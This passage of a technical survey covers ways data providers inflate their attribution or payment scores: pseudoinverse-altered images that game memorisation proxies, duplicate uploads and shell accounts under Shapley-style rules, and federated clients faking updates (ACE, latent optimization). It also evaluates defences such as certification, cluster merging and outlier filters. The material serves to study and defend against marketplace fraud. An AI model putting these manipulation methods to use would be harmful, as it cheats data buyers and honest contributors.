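A study with a retraining-based measure sheds some light on this. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, consider sellers in a data marketplace who alter only their own images, do not cooperate with each other and do not know exactly how the marketplace values data. The score under attack is label memorisation, which concerns one training example's effect on the model's answer for that same example:

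$$\text{mem}(z) \;=\; \Pr[\text{correct on } z \mid z \text{ in training}] \;-\; \Pr[\text{correct on } z \mid z \text{ left out}]$$

If models trained on a particular photograph label it correctly 90% of the time and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.6. A typical picture scores near zero because models can learn to label it correctly from the other data. A higher score therefore means that including the example has a larger real effect. Computing the score properly takes thousands of training runs, so marketplaces would more likely use proxies that need less computation. Do and colleagues tested three kinds: how sharply the loss curves around the image, how slowly the model becomes confident about it during training, and how easily a membership-inference attack can tell that it was in the training set.

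In one study, researchers altered 10, 100 or 1,000 images at a time and kept every label. One test replaced images with pictures from an unrelated data set, such as clothing among handwritten digits. Another used DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an image. A third changed the pixels to move each image as far as possible from the original.

Their most effective attack treats the image as a matrix of pixel values, calculates its pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) and rescales the result. The output looks nothing like the original picture, but the seller can produce it without a model, queries or knowledge of other people's data.

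The table gives the average percentile rank of 100 such images among all CIFAR-10 training images, for ResNet-18. An unaltered image should rank near the 50th percentile.

| Images (from Do and colleagues) | Loss curvature | Confidence during training | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51.2 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Replaced from another data set | 84.1 | 97.5 | 68.0 |
| Pseudoinverse | 78.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
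| Moved far from the original | 48.7 | 96.7 | 63.8 |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 50.7 | 50.4 | 60.6 |

The experiments on the retraining-based score used 100 trained models per run instead of thousands. With ten altered digits and a VGG-11 network, the pseudoinverse images raised label memorisation from 0.01 to 0.63, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.23 to 0.66. These images did affect the trained model, so a more accurate attribution method would confirm their high scores.

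Clothing pictures from an unrelated data set raised the confidence proxy but barely changed label memorisation, which is measured by retraining. With 100 altered images among the handwritten digits, the proxy rose by 0.80 for the clothing pictures and by 0.85 for the pseudoinverse images, so a buyer relying on it would value the two almost equally. Label memorisation rose by 0.02 for the clothing pictures and by 0.36 for the pseudoinverse images. The two scores are not on comparable scales, but the proxy did not reflect the clear difference found by retraining.

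Neither alteration helped the buyer. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was 78.8% with honest data and 77.9% when 1,000 pseudoinverse images made up 2% of the training set. Do and colleagues conclude that checking test accuracy would not detect the attack. The results also show that the seller charges for influence that did not improve the model.

The gain per image also shrank as the seller altered more images. For VGG-11 on handwritten digits, the pseudoinverse images raised label memorisation by 0.62 when there were ten, 0.36 when there were 100 and 0.20 when there were 1,000. This is probably because the altered images resemble each other, so the model can learn what is in any one of them from the rest. A seller with a large catalogue would therefore do better to alter only a small part of it.

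Do and colleagues also included a noise control. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten images with random noise had a loss curvature of 0.13, compared with 0.36 for ten pseudoinverse images and about 0.09 for unaltered images. With 1,000 images, the curvature of the noisy ones fell to 0.01. Noise therefore had little effect here and sometimes lowered the score, whereas it added 32% in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The effect of an arbitrary change seems to depend on the score, so the control has to be run again for each one.

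DeepFool's failure is harder to reconcile with the Outlier Attack. Both methods make small changes that push a picture towards or across the border between two classes, yet the DeepFool images stayed near the average on two of the three proxies. Starting from images already close to the border improved the result only slightly. DeepFool may fail because it stops as soon as the prediction flips, so the model learns the altered picture easily from similar ones. The results may also differ because memorisation concerns a picture's effect on itself, while Wang and colleagues measured its rank on test cases. The Outlier Attack alone does not show that any picture near a decision border will score high.

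The theory behind the pseudoinverse attack is weaker than the experiments. Do and colleagues argue that an accurate learning algorithm must memorise certain inputs, and that functions whose output changes sharply with the data, such as an inverse, produce such inputs. Their proof constructs one algorithm with low memorisation and shows that it answers one specially built question badly, which does not establish that every accurate classifier will memorise pseudoinverse images. The attack also rescales its output, which limits the unbounded sensitivity that motivated it. The theory is better treated as a useful heuristic that suggested the attack than as a proof that it works.

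A human inspector would probably reject a pseudoinverse image labelled "7". Do and colleagues argue that inspection does not scale to large data sets and that meaningless-looking images can still be useful for training. Both points are reasonable, but Do and colleagues did not test whether a simple automatic filter could find the images. The Outlier Attack is a more serious problem for a payer who inspects the data, because its photographs are nearly unchanged.

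The attack also works beyond small images. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it raised the confidence proxy from 0.02 to about 0.87. Do and colleagues also attacked BERT, a language model they used to sort news articles by topic. They altered articles by negating each word's vocabulary index, which turned the text into gibberish and raised the confidence proxy from 0.04 to between 0.39 and 0.61, depending on how many articles they altered.

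### Altering music by hand

Symbolic music represents a piece as a sequence of notes instead of a recording. It is harder to alter imperceptibly than an image, because a note can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel's brightness can. Two student projects advised by Jiaqi Ma, one of Wang's co-authors, looked for alterations that a person could understand and make without optimisation.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Generative AI* (2025) tried several simple rules, such as copying influential pieces into another one, and reports that they can produce data that fools attribution. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026) used chords, recurring motifs and arpeggios (chords played one note at a time), and suggests that structural patterns in text and code may be open to similar attacks. Both are presentation abstracts without figures, so they are evidence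 that the approach is plausible but don't show how much a musician could gain.

If the finding holds up, an attacker would not need the machine-learning skills and computing power that the Shadow Attack requires, because a composer could write arpeggios into a track in an afternoon. The payer would also find it hard to object, because composers often choose arpeggios for musical reasons. Copying other people's influential pieces is easier to condemn, since it also takes credit from them.

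### Defences

Researchers have done little to defend against altered data. Gao and colleagues, who studied inflated credit in federated learning, remarked in May 2026 that the literature rarely considers participants who manipulate their scores. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a defence against copies and false identities, but not against altered data.

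Li, Li and Chen put an interval around each TRAK score, meant to contain the score under any shift of the training data up to a chosen size. If the intervals of two training images do not overlap, their order is certified, meaning no shift up to that size can reverse it. When they measured shifts by the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, the intervals for CIFAR-10 were too wide to certify any pairs. With a distance that accounts for how much the features vary in each direction, they certified 68.7% of pairs. They trained only the 5,130 parameters in the last layer of a ResNet-18.

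The certificate offers less protection than it seems to. The scores are unchanged, so a developer who pays by score would pay the same amounts. The new distance treats a shift along a direction with little variation as a long one, and these are the directions in which a tiny change to a picture moves a TRAK score most. An attacker's change could therefore look minute in pixels and still be too large for the certificate to cover. The increase from 0% to 68.7% comes from measuring shifts differently and is not evidence that scores became harder to move. The experiments also did not include images built to raise a score.

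Self-influence may be more useful as a warning sign. Li, Li and Chen mislabelled 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, then found 94.1% of them by inspecting the 20% of images with the highest self-influence. About 4,700 of those 10,000 images were mislabelled, so more than half were labelled correctly. A developer that withheld payment for all 10,000 would fail to pay for more than a tenth of the correctly labelled images, including some images of the rare plants that the app most needs.

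A limit on self-influence would also limit the score on any test case, because TRAK scores obey an inequality:

$$|\text{score}(z, z_{\text{test}})| \;\le\; \sqrt{SI(z_{\text{test}})\times SI(z)}$$

Here $SI$ is self-influence. If both self-influences are 1, the score can be at most 1, but an ordinary photograph might score only 0.1 because its features point in a different direction from those of the user's picture. An attacker could turn the photograph's features towards those of the user's picture and approach a score of 1 without changing its self-influence. A limit of this kind should therefore hinder the Outlier Attack, which makes pictures unusual, more than a Shadow Attack that aims at typical test cases.

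As a remedy, Do and colleagues suggest training with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. Under a strict guarantee, no image can have a high label memorisation score, whether or not a seller has altered it. But unaltered images would also score close to zero, so the marketplace would have little basis for telling valuable images from worthless ones.

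## Copies and false identities in payment rules

A provider can also raise its payment without altering any photographs, by uploading the same files several times or spreading them over several accounts. Under many payment rules, it then counts as several contributors. In the earlier example, the botanical garden raised its Data Shapley score from 10 to 13.3 by splitting its collection between two accounts.

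### What copies earn

Suppose the garden and the photography club hold the same set of pictures, and any one copy of the set gives the app its full value of 1. Under Data Shapley, each provider receives 1/2. If the club enters a second copy under another name, the three identical entries earn 1/3 each and the club collects 2/3. If the club enters $m$ copies in total, it collects $m/(m+1)$.

Data Shapley belongs to a family of rules called semivalues, which average the value an entry adds to groups of other entries, with weights that depend only on group size. The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the group containing all the other entries.

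In the copying game, an entry adds value only to the empty group, since any other group already has the pictures. Each entry therefore earns the weight the rule gives to the empty group. When the club enters $m$ copies and the garden enters one, each entry earns $1/(m+1)$ under Data Shapley, $1/2^m$ under the Banzhaf value and 0 under leave-one-out, and the club receives $m$ times that amount.

| Copies the club enters | Data Shapley | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out |
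|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

Each new copy halves the Banzhaf score of every entry, so the club earns no more from two copies than from one, and it earns less from three. Under leave-one-out, copying earns the club nothing here, but only because the rule pays nobody, including the garden.

The Banzhaf value loses its protection if the developer divides a fixed pool. Banzhaf scores need not add up to the total value, and with three club copies the four equal scores sum to only 1/2. If the developer scales them up to pay out the whole pool, each entry receives a quarter and the club again collects 3/4. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* therefore reports raw Banzhaf scores separately and notes that rescaling can turn a loss from splitting into a gain.

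The rules rank differently if the app works only with both the garden's pictures and the club's. Data Shapley again pays each 1/2, but the garden collects 2/3 if it splits its pictures between two accounts that are both needed. The Banzhaf value pays the garden 1/2 for one or two accounts and 3/8 for three, as before. Leave-one-out now pays every entry 1, because the app stops working if any entry is removed, so the garden doubles its income by splitting in two. Neither this game nor the previous one shows which rule is safest in general. Real training data also differs from both games, because extra copies make a model train on the same picture more often, which changes the model.

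Under Data Shapley, each further copy earns the club less than the one before. From a $1,000 fund, the second copy adds $167, the third $83 and the fourth $50. A fee of $100 for each additional account would make a third copy unprofitable. A fee above $167 would make even a second copy unprofitable, but honest providers who need a second account would also have to pay it.

Economists and computer scientists had already looked for replication-robust payoffs, meaning payment rules under which copying does not raise the copier's income. In 2022, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues studied games with diminishing returns, where an entry adds less to a group that already has more data. They found that in such games the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out discourage genuine contributors from copying their own data but remain vulnerable to "pure infringers", who contribute only copies of other people's data,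 according to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

In the copying game, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both pay the garden 1 when it alone holds the pictures. If a stranger uploads a copy, the Banzhaf value pays each of them 1/2, so the stranger profits. Leave-one-out pays both nothing, so the garden loses its income.

Two other proposals change what the payer measures. Falconer and colleagues redesign the performance measure using the "do" operation from causal inference, though Lee and colleagues point out that such a measure is not always available. In 2021, Xu and colleagues proposed a volume-based measure of data value that copies do not inflate. According to *Quotient Semivalues*, their method does not address paraphrased copies or a collection split among several accounts.

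### Duplicating pieces in a music model

TRAK does not average over groups, so the calculation for the copying game does not apply to it. Deng and colleagues tested duplication on a model that generates piano music. They picked three training pieces, added between 1 and 100 extra copies of each, and summed the TRAK scores of each piece and its copies over 178 generated pieces. For one of the three, the total was 5.128 without extra copies, −0.112 with one and 0.004 with 100. They conclude that TRAK is robust to this kind of attack.

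The evidence for that is thin, because only one of the three pieces had a large positive total to lose. Another began at 0.188 and moved between −0.308 and 0.132 as copies were added to the training set. The third began at −4.187 and rose to 0.410 with a single copy, so duplication would help a provider if negative scores count against it.

It is also odd that one extra copy removed almost the entire total of 5.128, because the total would stay roughly the same if the piece and its copy merely shared the credit. Unstable scores may be part of the reason. When Deng and colleagues repeated training from different random starts, only a small portion of the scores differed from zero at the 5% level, although the highest-ranked scores were more reliable. A sum of positive and negative scores is also a poor guide to income if the developer pays for top places in the ranking.

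In a second test, they counted how many generated pieces had an altered piece among their 50 highest scores. They made the altered piece by copying a segment from a high-scoring piece into one that had never reached the top 50 for any generated piece. A piece in this model is a sequence of 256 events, such as a note starting or a change in loudness. Copying one event put the altered piece in the top 50 for 17 generated pieces with one source piece and 19 with another. With 32 copied events, the counts were 33 and 26.

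A single event contains almost none of the source's music, and the counts did not grow steadily with the length of the segment. Part of the jump may therefore come from disturbing the piece, just as random noise raised the scores of photographs. Replacing events at random would separate this effect from that of copying.

### Splitting a collection among several accounts

A developer with thousands of examples may prefer to score each provider's collection as a single entry, because there are far fewer providers than examples. Applying Data Shapley to whole collections gives the group Shapley value. Lee and colleagues show that this method rewards a "shell company attack", in which a provider divides its collection among several nominal owners.

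Suppose the garden and the club each hold two batches of photographs, and all four batches are equally good. One batch raises the app's accuracy by 10 points, two by 16, three by 19 and four by 20. If each enters its two batches together, the garden adds 16 points when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 10. If the garden instead puts each batch in a separate account, the club is equally likely to come first, in the middle or last. The garden then adds 4, 11 or 16 points in total; when the club is in the middle, the garden's first account adds 10 and its second adds 1. The garden's score rises to the average of the three totals, 10.33, and the club's falls to 9.67.

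Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a provider's expected total when everyone's data come from the same distribution and the gains from additional data shrink, but by less each time. In the example, the gains are 10, 6, 3 and 1, so they shrink by 4, 3 and 2. Learning curves that level off often have this shape. The size of the advantage depends on how abruptly the curve levels off. Splitting earns the garden about 3% more here, but earned it a third more when either half of its collection was enough.

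The Faithful Group Shapley Value removes the advantage by computing a Data Shapley score for every example and adding up the scores of each provider's examples. Each batch in the example scores 5, so the garden's total is 10 however many accounts it opens. Lee and colleagues derive the rule from five axioms:

- **Null player:** a group whose data never change the model's performance scores zero.
- **Symmetry:** two groups of the same size whose examples are interchangeable, one for one, have equal scores.
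- **Linearity:** if the payer combines two performance measures with fixed weights, the scores combine with the same weights.
- **Efficiency:** the scores of all groups add up to the value of the full training set.
- **Faithfulness:** a group's score does not depend on how the remaining data are divided into groups.

Only one rule satisfies all five axioms. If every example has a separate owner, the first four are the axioms that uniquely determine the ordinary Shapley value. If one provider instead owns ten of the examples and the others stay separate, faithfulness keeps the other owners' scores unchanged and efficiency keeps the total unchanged. The provider must therefore receive the sum of the scores its ten examples would receive under separate ownership. Faithfulness also implies that it receives that sum however the others regroup.

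A payer might dispute the faithfulness axiom. A provider usually decides whether to supply its whole collection, and the group Shapley value describes that choice directly. The faithful version averages over training sets that no negotiation would produce, such as half of the garden's pictures with a third of the club's.

It also requires more computation, which Lee and colleagues reduce by rewriting the sum:

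$$\text{FGSV}(S_0) \;=\; \frac{s_0}{n}\big[U(\text{all data})-U(\text{no data})\big] \;+\; \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} T(s)$$

Here $S_0$ is the provider's group of $s_0$ examples, $n$ is the number of examples in the whole training set, and $U$ is performance. The first term pays the provider according to how many examples it has. The terms $T(s)$ correct for quality by comparing the provider's examples with everyone else's in training sets of size $s$. For larger sets, the algorithm estimates the difference by training on a random subset plus one of the provider's examples, then training again with that example replaced by someone else's.

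For a large group, the number of evaluations grows roughly in proportion to $n$ under assumptions about how stable the training is, compared with $n^2$ for estimating every score and adding them up. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with seven others on artificial games of 64 to 256 players with known correct scores, and it had the lowest error overall. In real use, however, each evaluation can require training a model.

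They also tested the attack on Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They calculated how much each brand contributed to 20 images generated from a prompt such as "A logo by Vodafone", then split Google's and Sprite's images into two accounts of 20 and 10 per brand. Under the group Shapley value, the two brands' shares rose substantially, and both exceeded Vodafone's share of the Vodafone logos. Under the faithful rule, the shares stayed stable, as expected, because regrouping does not change a sum. The experiment therefore mainly shows that estimation error did not make the shares unstable and that the group Shapley value can fail badly.

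Group scores can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Lee and colleagues trained a model on 442 diabetes patients, grouped the patients in seven ways by combinations of sex, age and body mass index, and added up the scores for each age category. Under the group Shapley value, the young, middle and old categories each ranked first in at least one grouping. The faithful rule ranked the young first in all seven.

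However, the faithful rule does not stop copying, because every copy is another example with its own score. The club in the copying game still collects $m/(m+1)$. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand and describe a general defence against both copying and splitting as an open problem.

### Merging copies into one entry

*Quotient Semivalues* starts from the result that if a rule always pays every account its exact Shapley score, some provider can gain by opening more accounts, as in the game with two indispensable collections. It proposes scoring clusters of apparent copies instead of accounts. The payer links any two examples that appear to be copies, using file fingerprints, similarity or records of origin, and every chain of linked examples becomes one cluster. The payer then reduces each cluster to a representative, for instance by deleting exact duplicates, applies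 Data Shapley or another semivalue to the clusters, and divides each cluster's payment among the accounts in it.

A provider is guaranteed to gain nothing from false accounts or copies if the manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and if the division within each cluster gives the provider's accounts together the same share as its one honest account. When these conditions fail, the possible gain has a limit that depends on how much extra share the accounts get within clusters, how much value moves into new clusters, how much the scores of the remaining clusters change, and the error in estimating the scores.

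The second condition is the harder one to meet in the copying game. The garden's pictures and the club's are identical, so they form one cluster worth 1. If the payer divides that value equally among accounts, a club with two accounts collects 2/3, as under Data Shapley. As with the garden's split collection, the payer needs evidence of who owns the accounts, such as identity checks or linked payment details.

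The guarantee also covers only payments. If the developer trains the released model on the raw uploads, ten copies of a picture still have ten times the weight of one copy in training.

The experiments used a logistic regression model and artificial data from eight providers with 60 examples each. One provider attacked, and the table shows its total score gain across all its accounts, averaged over 50 runs. In the merged versions, the payer applied Data Shapley to the clusters.

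| Attack (from *Quotient Semivalues*) | Data Shapley | Banzhaf, not rescaled | Leave-one-out | Merged by similarity | Merged by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Merging by similarity eliminated the gain from copies but did not affect the plain split, because the three accounts held different examples. Only knowledge of the true owners helped there. A flat payment per example prevented a gain from the split but not from copies, with gains of 1.00 and 1.77 respectively. The leave-one-out figures are too unstable to interpret, with standard errors of about 0.4.

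*Quotient Semivalues* suggests combining the two defences by first merging copies and then adding up the Shapley scores of each provider's merged units, as in the faithful rule. This still requires a fair way to divide clusters with several owners. It also doesn't protect against federated participants who misreport data that the payer never sees, or against a valuer who picks a convenient performance measure.

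### Finding near-copies, and the cost of mistakes

The payer needs a threshold for deciding when two examples are near-copies. The experiments used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. If the threshold is too high, altered copies earn separate payments, and if it is too low, the payer merges examples from unrelated providers.

The right threshold varied with the kind of data. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs and news articles, with four providers holding 50 examples each, near-copies gave the attacker a gain of 1.07 on photographs and 1.72 on articles without merging. A threshold of 0.90 or higher removed the gain on photographs. On articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 and above the gain was 1.78.

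The reversal comes from how the experiments made near-copies, by adding random noise to the features. The photographs' feature vectors had a norm of about 28 and the articles' a norm of 1, so the same amount of noise left a photograph's copy with a similarity of 0.9998 and an article's copy with about 0.92. A threshold of 0.95 therefore missed the articles' copies. A real cheat would more likely crop a photograph or paraphrase an article, and these tests give little evidence of how well the method would catch that.

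*Quotient Semivalues* gives a procedure for choosing the threshold before any attack occurs. The study calibrated it on film reviews and tested it on STL-10, another set of photographs. The procedure predicted that thresholds of 0.78 or more would be safe. The measured gain was 1.00 (no gain) at thresholds of 0.80 or more, 1.70 at 0.75 and 2.00 at 0.65 or less. Because the attack also gained nothing on these photographs under plain Data Shapley, the test cannot show that merging removes a gain. It does confirm that a low threshold can create one.

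Wrong merges can be worse than no defence when the payer divides each cluster's payment equally among accounts. Suppose the software puts the seed company's photograph in a cluster with those of two unrelated photographers. With one account, the company receives a third of the payment, but with three accounts it receives three fifths. In simulations of this rule, wrongly linking 40% of the unrelated pairs raised the attacker's gain to 2.46, compared with 1.71 under plain Data Shapley. Missing 40% of the true links raised it only to 1.13. With 20% of unrelated pairs wrongly linked, dividing clusters according to the number of distinct examples each account holds lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

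Honest providers with similar data can lose points when the software mistakes their batches for near-copies. In the example with four equally good batches, suppose two independent photographers supplied the two single batches and the club supplied the rest. Scored separately, the photographers earn 10.33 points between them. If the software scores their batches as one entry, they earn 10. If it also keeps only one of the two batches, they earn 6.5, and the club's score rises from 9.67 to 12.5. People who photograph the same popular garden in the same week are at particular risk, because a chain of fairly similar pictures can link collections that have little in common. A rival could also upload pictures to complete such a chain.

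When most examples are unique, merging hardly reduces the number of entries, and scoring clusters can require much more computation than scoring providers. In an exploratory run with eight providers and 100 news articles each, one random seed took 2 hours and 19 minutes. The corresponding run on photographs did not finish within its four-hour limit.

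## Inflated credit in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters, and the server averages these updates to produce the next model. This suits hospitals or banks that are not allowed to share records. It also removes the payer's defences against copied data, because the payer never receives the files and so cannot compare them.

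Suppose the botanical garden, the seed company and the photography club keep their photographs on their own computers, and the plant app's developer runs the server. It could pay them by the federated Shapley value, which Tianhao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Unlike ordinary Data Shapley, it needs no extra training runs, because it reuses the updates that the clients have already sent:

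$$\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[U_t(S\cup\{i\})-U_t(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of clients and $T$ is the number of rounds. $U_t(S)$ is the performance of the model the server gets in round $t$ by averaging only the updates from group $S$, usually measured as accuracy on the server's validation data.

Suppose the garden and the club are the only clients, and the model identifies 60% of the validation pictures at the start of a round. The garden's update alone would raise this to 66%, the club's alone to 64%, and the average of the two to 68%. The garden adds 6 points if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, so it earns the average, 5, for the round. The club earns 3 by the same calculation. The server scores only the updates and cannot check which data produced them, or whether any data did.

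### Credit without training

*ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a client can earn credit without training. The attacker keeps the last few versions of the shared model, extrapolates the model's next change, and sends the result as its own update. For a small network, this took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

The attacker was the client that ranked last of ten without an attack. In one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the attacker rose to second place under a method that scores each client by its own model's validation accuracy.

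Xu and colleagues write that the shared model's accuracy was, at worst, within 1% of the best result, but their figures show larger gaps. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.4% under the attack, 71.8% without one, and 73.1% when the client instead enlarged its data set with rotated and cropped copies. In other tests, accuracy rose under the attack by up to 3.75 points. They explain that the extrapolated update replaced one trained on poor data and carried information from the other clients. The model might have gained about as much if the attacker had not taken part, so this improvement is a weak argument for paying the attacker.

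### The latent optimization attack

Gao and colleagues studied a client that does train, but partly on images it has generated. The client needs a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image, and in the experiments somebody had already trained the decoder on the same kind of images as the task. In each round the client generates a small batch, labels it with classes that its own data lack or barely cover, and adjusts the latent vector $z$ to lower the sum of three terms:

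$$\mathcal{L}(z)\;=\;\big[1-\cos(g_z,\,r)\big]\;+\;\big|\,\|g_z\|-\|r\|\,\big|\;+\;\mathrm{CE}(z)$$

$g_z$ is the gradient on the generated images, and $r$ is a reference for the direction in which the shared model is moving. The first term is small when training on the images would move the model in that direction. The second keeps the gradient about as large as the reference, so that its size does not expose the client. The third is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the images recognisable to the model as members of their classes. Gao and colleagues weighted the three terms equally and did not tune the weights. The client then trains on its real and generated images together, sends the update, and starts the next round from the latent vector it has just found.

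Gao and colleagues first define the reference as the change in the shared model since the previous round, which every client can see. But their description of the full algorithm uses the median of the honest clients' updates, which is hidden from all clients. If the experiments used the median, the attacker had information that it would not have under the stated threat model.

A client with no pictures of a class, such as ferns, tends to make the shared model worse at that class. Adding generated pictures of ferns reduces this harm, and the federated Shapley value counts the difference in every round and every group of clients.

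The experiments had ten clients, each with about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The attacker was again the client that ranked last when there was no attack. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

| Data and network (from Gao and colleagues) | Attacker's share, before and after | Rank after | Accuracy, before and after | Change in points |
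|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.055 → 0.168 | 2 | 76.8% → 77.6% | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.076 | 6 | 70.1% → 77.2% | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.116 | 4 | 71.6% → 69.7% | −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.074 | 6 | 73.1% → 72.2% | −0.9 |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.089 | 7 | 64.5% → 60.1% | −4.4 |
| FashionMNIST, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.107 | 5 | 73.2% → 69.6% | −3.6 |
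| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.000 → 0.093 | 6 | 84.1% → 81.2% | −2.9 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 → 0.095 | 7 | 75.7% → 77.7% | +2.1 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.000 → 0.126 | 6 | 83.5% → 81.1% | −2.4 |

In all nine settings, the attacker rose from last place to between second and seventh. In four of them, its share exceeded the 0.10 that each of the ten clients would get from an equal split. Its share grew steadily as it used more synthetic data. Clients that already ranked high gained little or slipped slightly in one set of tests, so starting from last place shows the attack at its strongest.

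Starting from last place also exaggerates the gain, because a client picked for coming last in one run will tend to do better in the next. Results from simpler attacks suggest by how much. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a client that flipped its labels rose from 0 to 0.045 and one that used random noise rose to 0.050, although these attacks cut the model's accuracy by about 9 and 7 points. It is therefore better to compare the 0.116 from latent optimization with these figures than with zero.

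### How the normalisation shapes the shares

Raw scores can be negative, so Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all of them and rescale the results to add up to 1. The lowest-scoring client therefore gets a share of zero, however much it helped. The attacker's zero shows only that nine other clients scored higher, but Gao and colleagues read it as a sign that the attacker contributed next to nothing.

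The procedure also exaggerates small differences. If three clients have raw scores of 5, 4 and 3, their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%, and raw scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 give the same shares. In the first example, if the third client raises its raw score from 3 to 4.5 while the others stay at 5 and 4, the shares become 67%, 0% and 33%, so the second client loses its entire share although its raw score is unchanged. This step may explain some of the redistribution among honest clients that Gao and colleagues report.

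A score gain cannot be calculated for most of these settings because the honest share is zero. The one clearly positive honest share, 0.055 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, is puzzling because the procedure should have set it to zero too. It may be an average over several runs. The ranks are more trustworthy than the shares because subtracting and rescaling do not change the order, but the ranks do not show how close the raw scores were.

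### Cheating or contributing

Gao and colleagues say that the attack keeps accuracy "within a narrow margin", and they describe it as "nearly unchanged" in their lay summary. Their formal definition requires the final accuracy to stay within a tolerance of the honest run but doesn't specify a value for that tolerance. In the table, changes in accuracy ranged from a 4.4-point drop to a 7.1-point gain. Accuracy fell in six of the nine settings, and the average change across all nine was a drop of 0.7 points.

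Some of these changes in accuracy are probably due to chance. Two comparisons that appear to test the same attack by the same client give final accuracies of 73.9% and 76.9%, and the tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so a change of two or three points may mean little. The fall of 4.4 points is harder to dismiss as chance. In that setting, a free rider, which does no useful training, left the model at 65.5%, more than 5 points above its accuracy under the attack.

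The attack does not touch the other nine clients' data, so a model trained without the attacker would reach the same accuracy in either case. The attacker's real effect therefore changes by as much as the final accuracy does, apart from random variation. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, the attacker's share rose from 0 to 0.089 while its real effect fell by about 4.4 points. This is manipulation by any definition, and the developer would pay more for a worse model.

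In the setting where accuracy rose by 7.1 points, the client looks more like a contributor. The decoder had learned from other images of the same kind, so the client used it to fill gaps in its classes with information its own photographs lacked. A developer might have gladly paid for this if the client had disclosed it. But the client's share in that setting was only 0.076, the second smallest of the nine, while it earned 0.126 on SVHN with VGG16, where the model got worse. Shares from different settings are not strictly comparable, but there is little sign here that credit followed usefulness.

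Gao and colleagues also tested imitation without the generated images, by having a client send an update that pointed in the reference direction and was scaled to an ordinary size. The last-placed client rose to seventh place, compared with fourth under the full attack. As with the extrapolated updates in *ACE*, a client can get some credit for repeating what the others have already taught the model.

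### Why outlier filters miss the attacker

The usual defense against a malicious client is to discard updates that differ too much from the rest. Gao and colleagues tested one such filter, geometry-based trimming, in three settings. It excluded the attacker's update between 0% and 2% of the time, whereas excluding one client in ten at random would do so 10% of the time. At least 98% of the clients that trimming excluded were honest.

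Trimming does worse than chance because the attacker steers its update towards the middle, whereas an honest client with unusual photographs stands out. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with five defences, none of which did better than about 3%. One of them, FoolsGold, looks for clients whose updates are too similar, and it never found the attacker. A server could instead flag very typical updates, but an honest client with varied data sends those too.

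### The Shadow and Outlier attacks

The earlier attacks, which raise scores through barely visible changes to contributed images, are much less effective here. Gao and colleagues tried them on clients that had ranked 2nd, 6th and 10th when honest. The Shadow Attack moved these clients to 3rd, 5th and 6th, and the Outlier Attack moved them to 5th, 7th and 8th. Latent optimization moved them to 1st, 4th and 4th.

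High scores for individual images do not necessarily earn an update high credit. Local training blends the altered images with thousands of others, the server averages the result with nine other updates, and the update's score then depends on accuracy. The Outlier Attack left the model with 67% to 69% accuracy, about 6 to 8 points below latent optimization, which an accuracy-based rule penalises. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because Wang and colleagues designed them for a different payment rule. Even so, the Shadow Attack moved the last client up to sixth place, which would be worth money in many schemes.

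### Using different data when the server is scoring

The federated Shapley value scores the same updates that train the model. A server can instead train the model first and then measure contributions by having the clients retrain on subsets of their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can exploit these extra runs. The server might tell the seed company to train on only one of its two batches of photographs, but it cannot check whether the company obeyed.

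Suppose the club has one batch, and all three batches are equally good. One batch raises the app's accuracy by 10 points, two by 16 and three by 19. Under Data Shapley each batch earns 6.33, so the company earns 12.67. Its score can also be written as a weighted sum of the performance of each model:

| Data used in the run | Weight in the company's score | Honest result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
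| All three batches | +2/3 | 19 | 19 |
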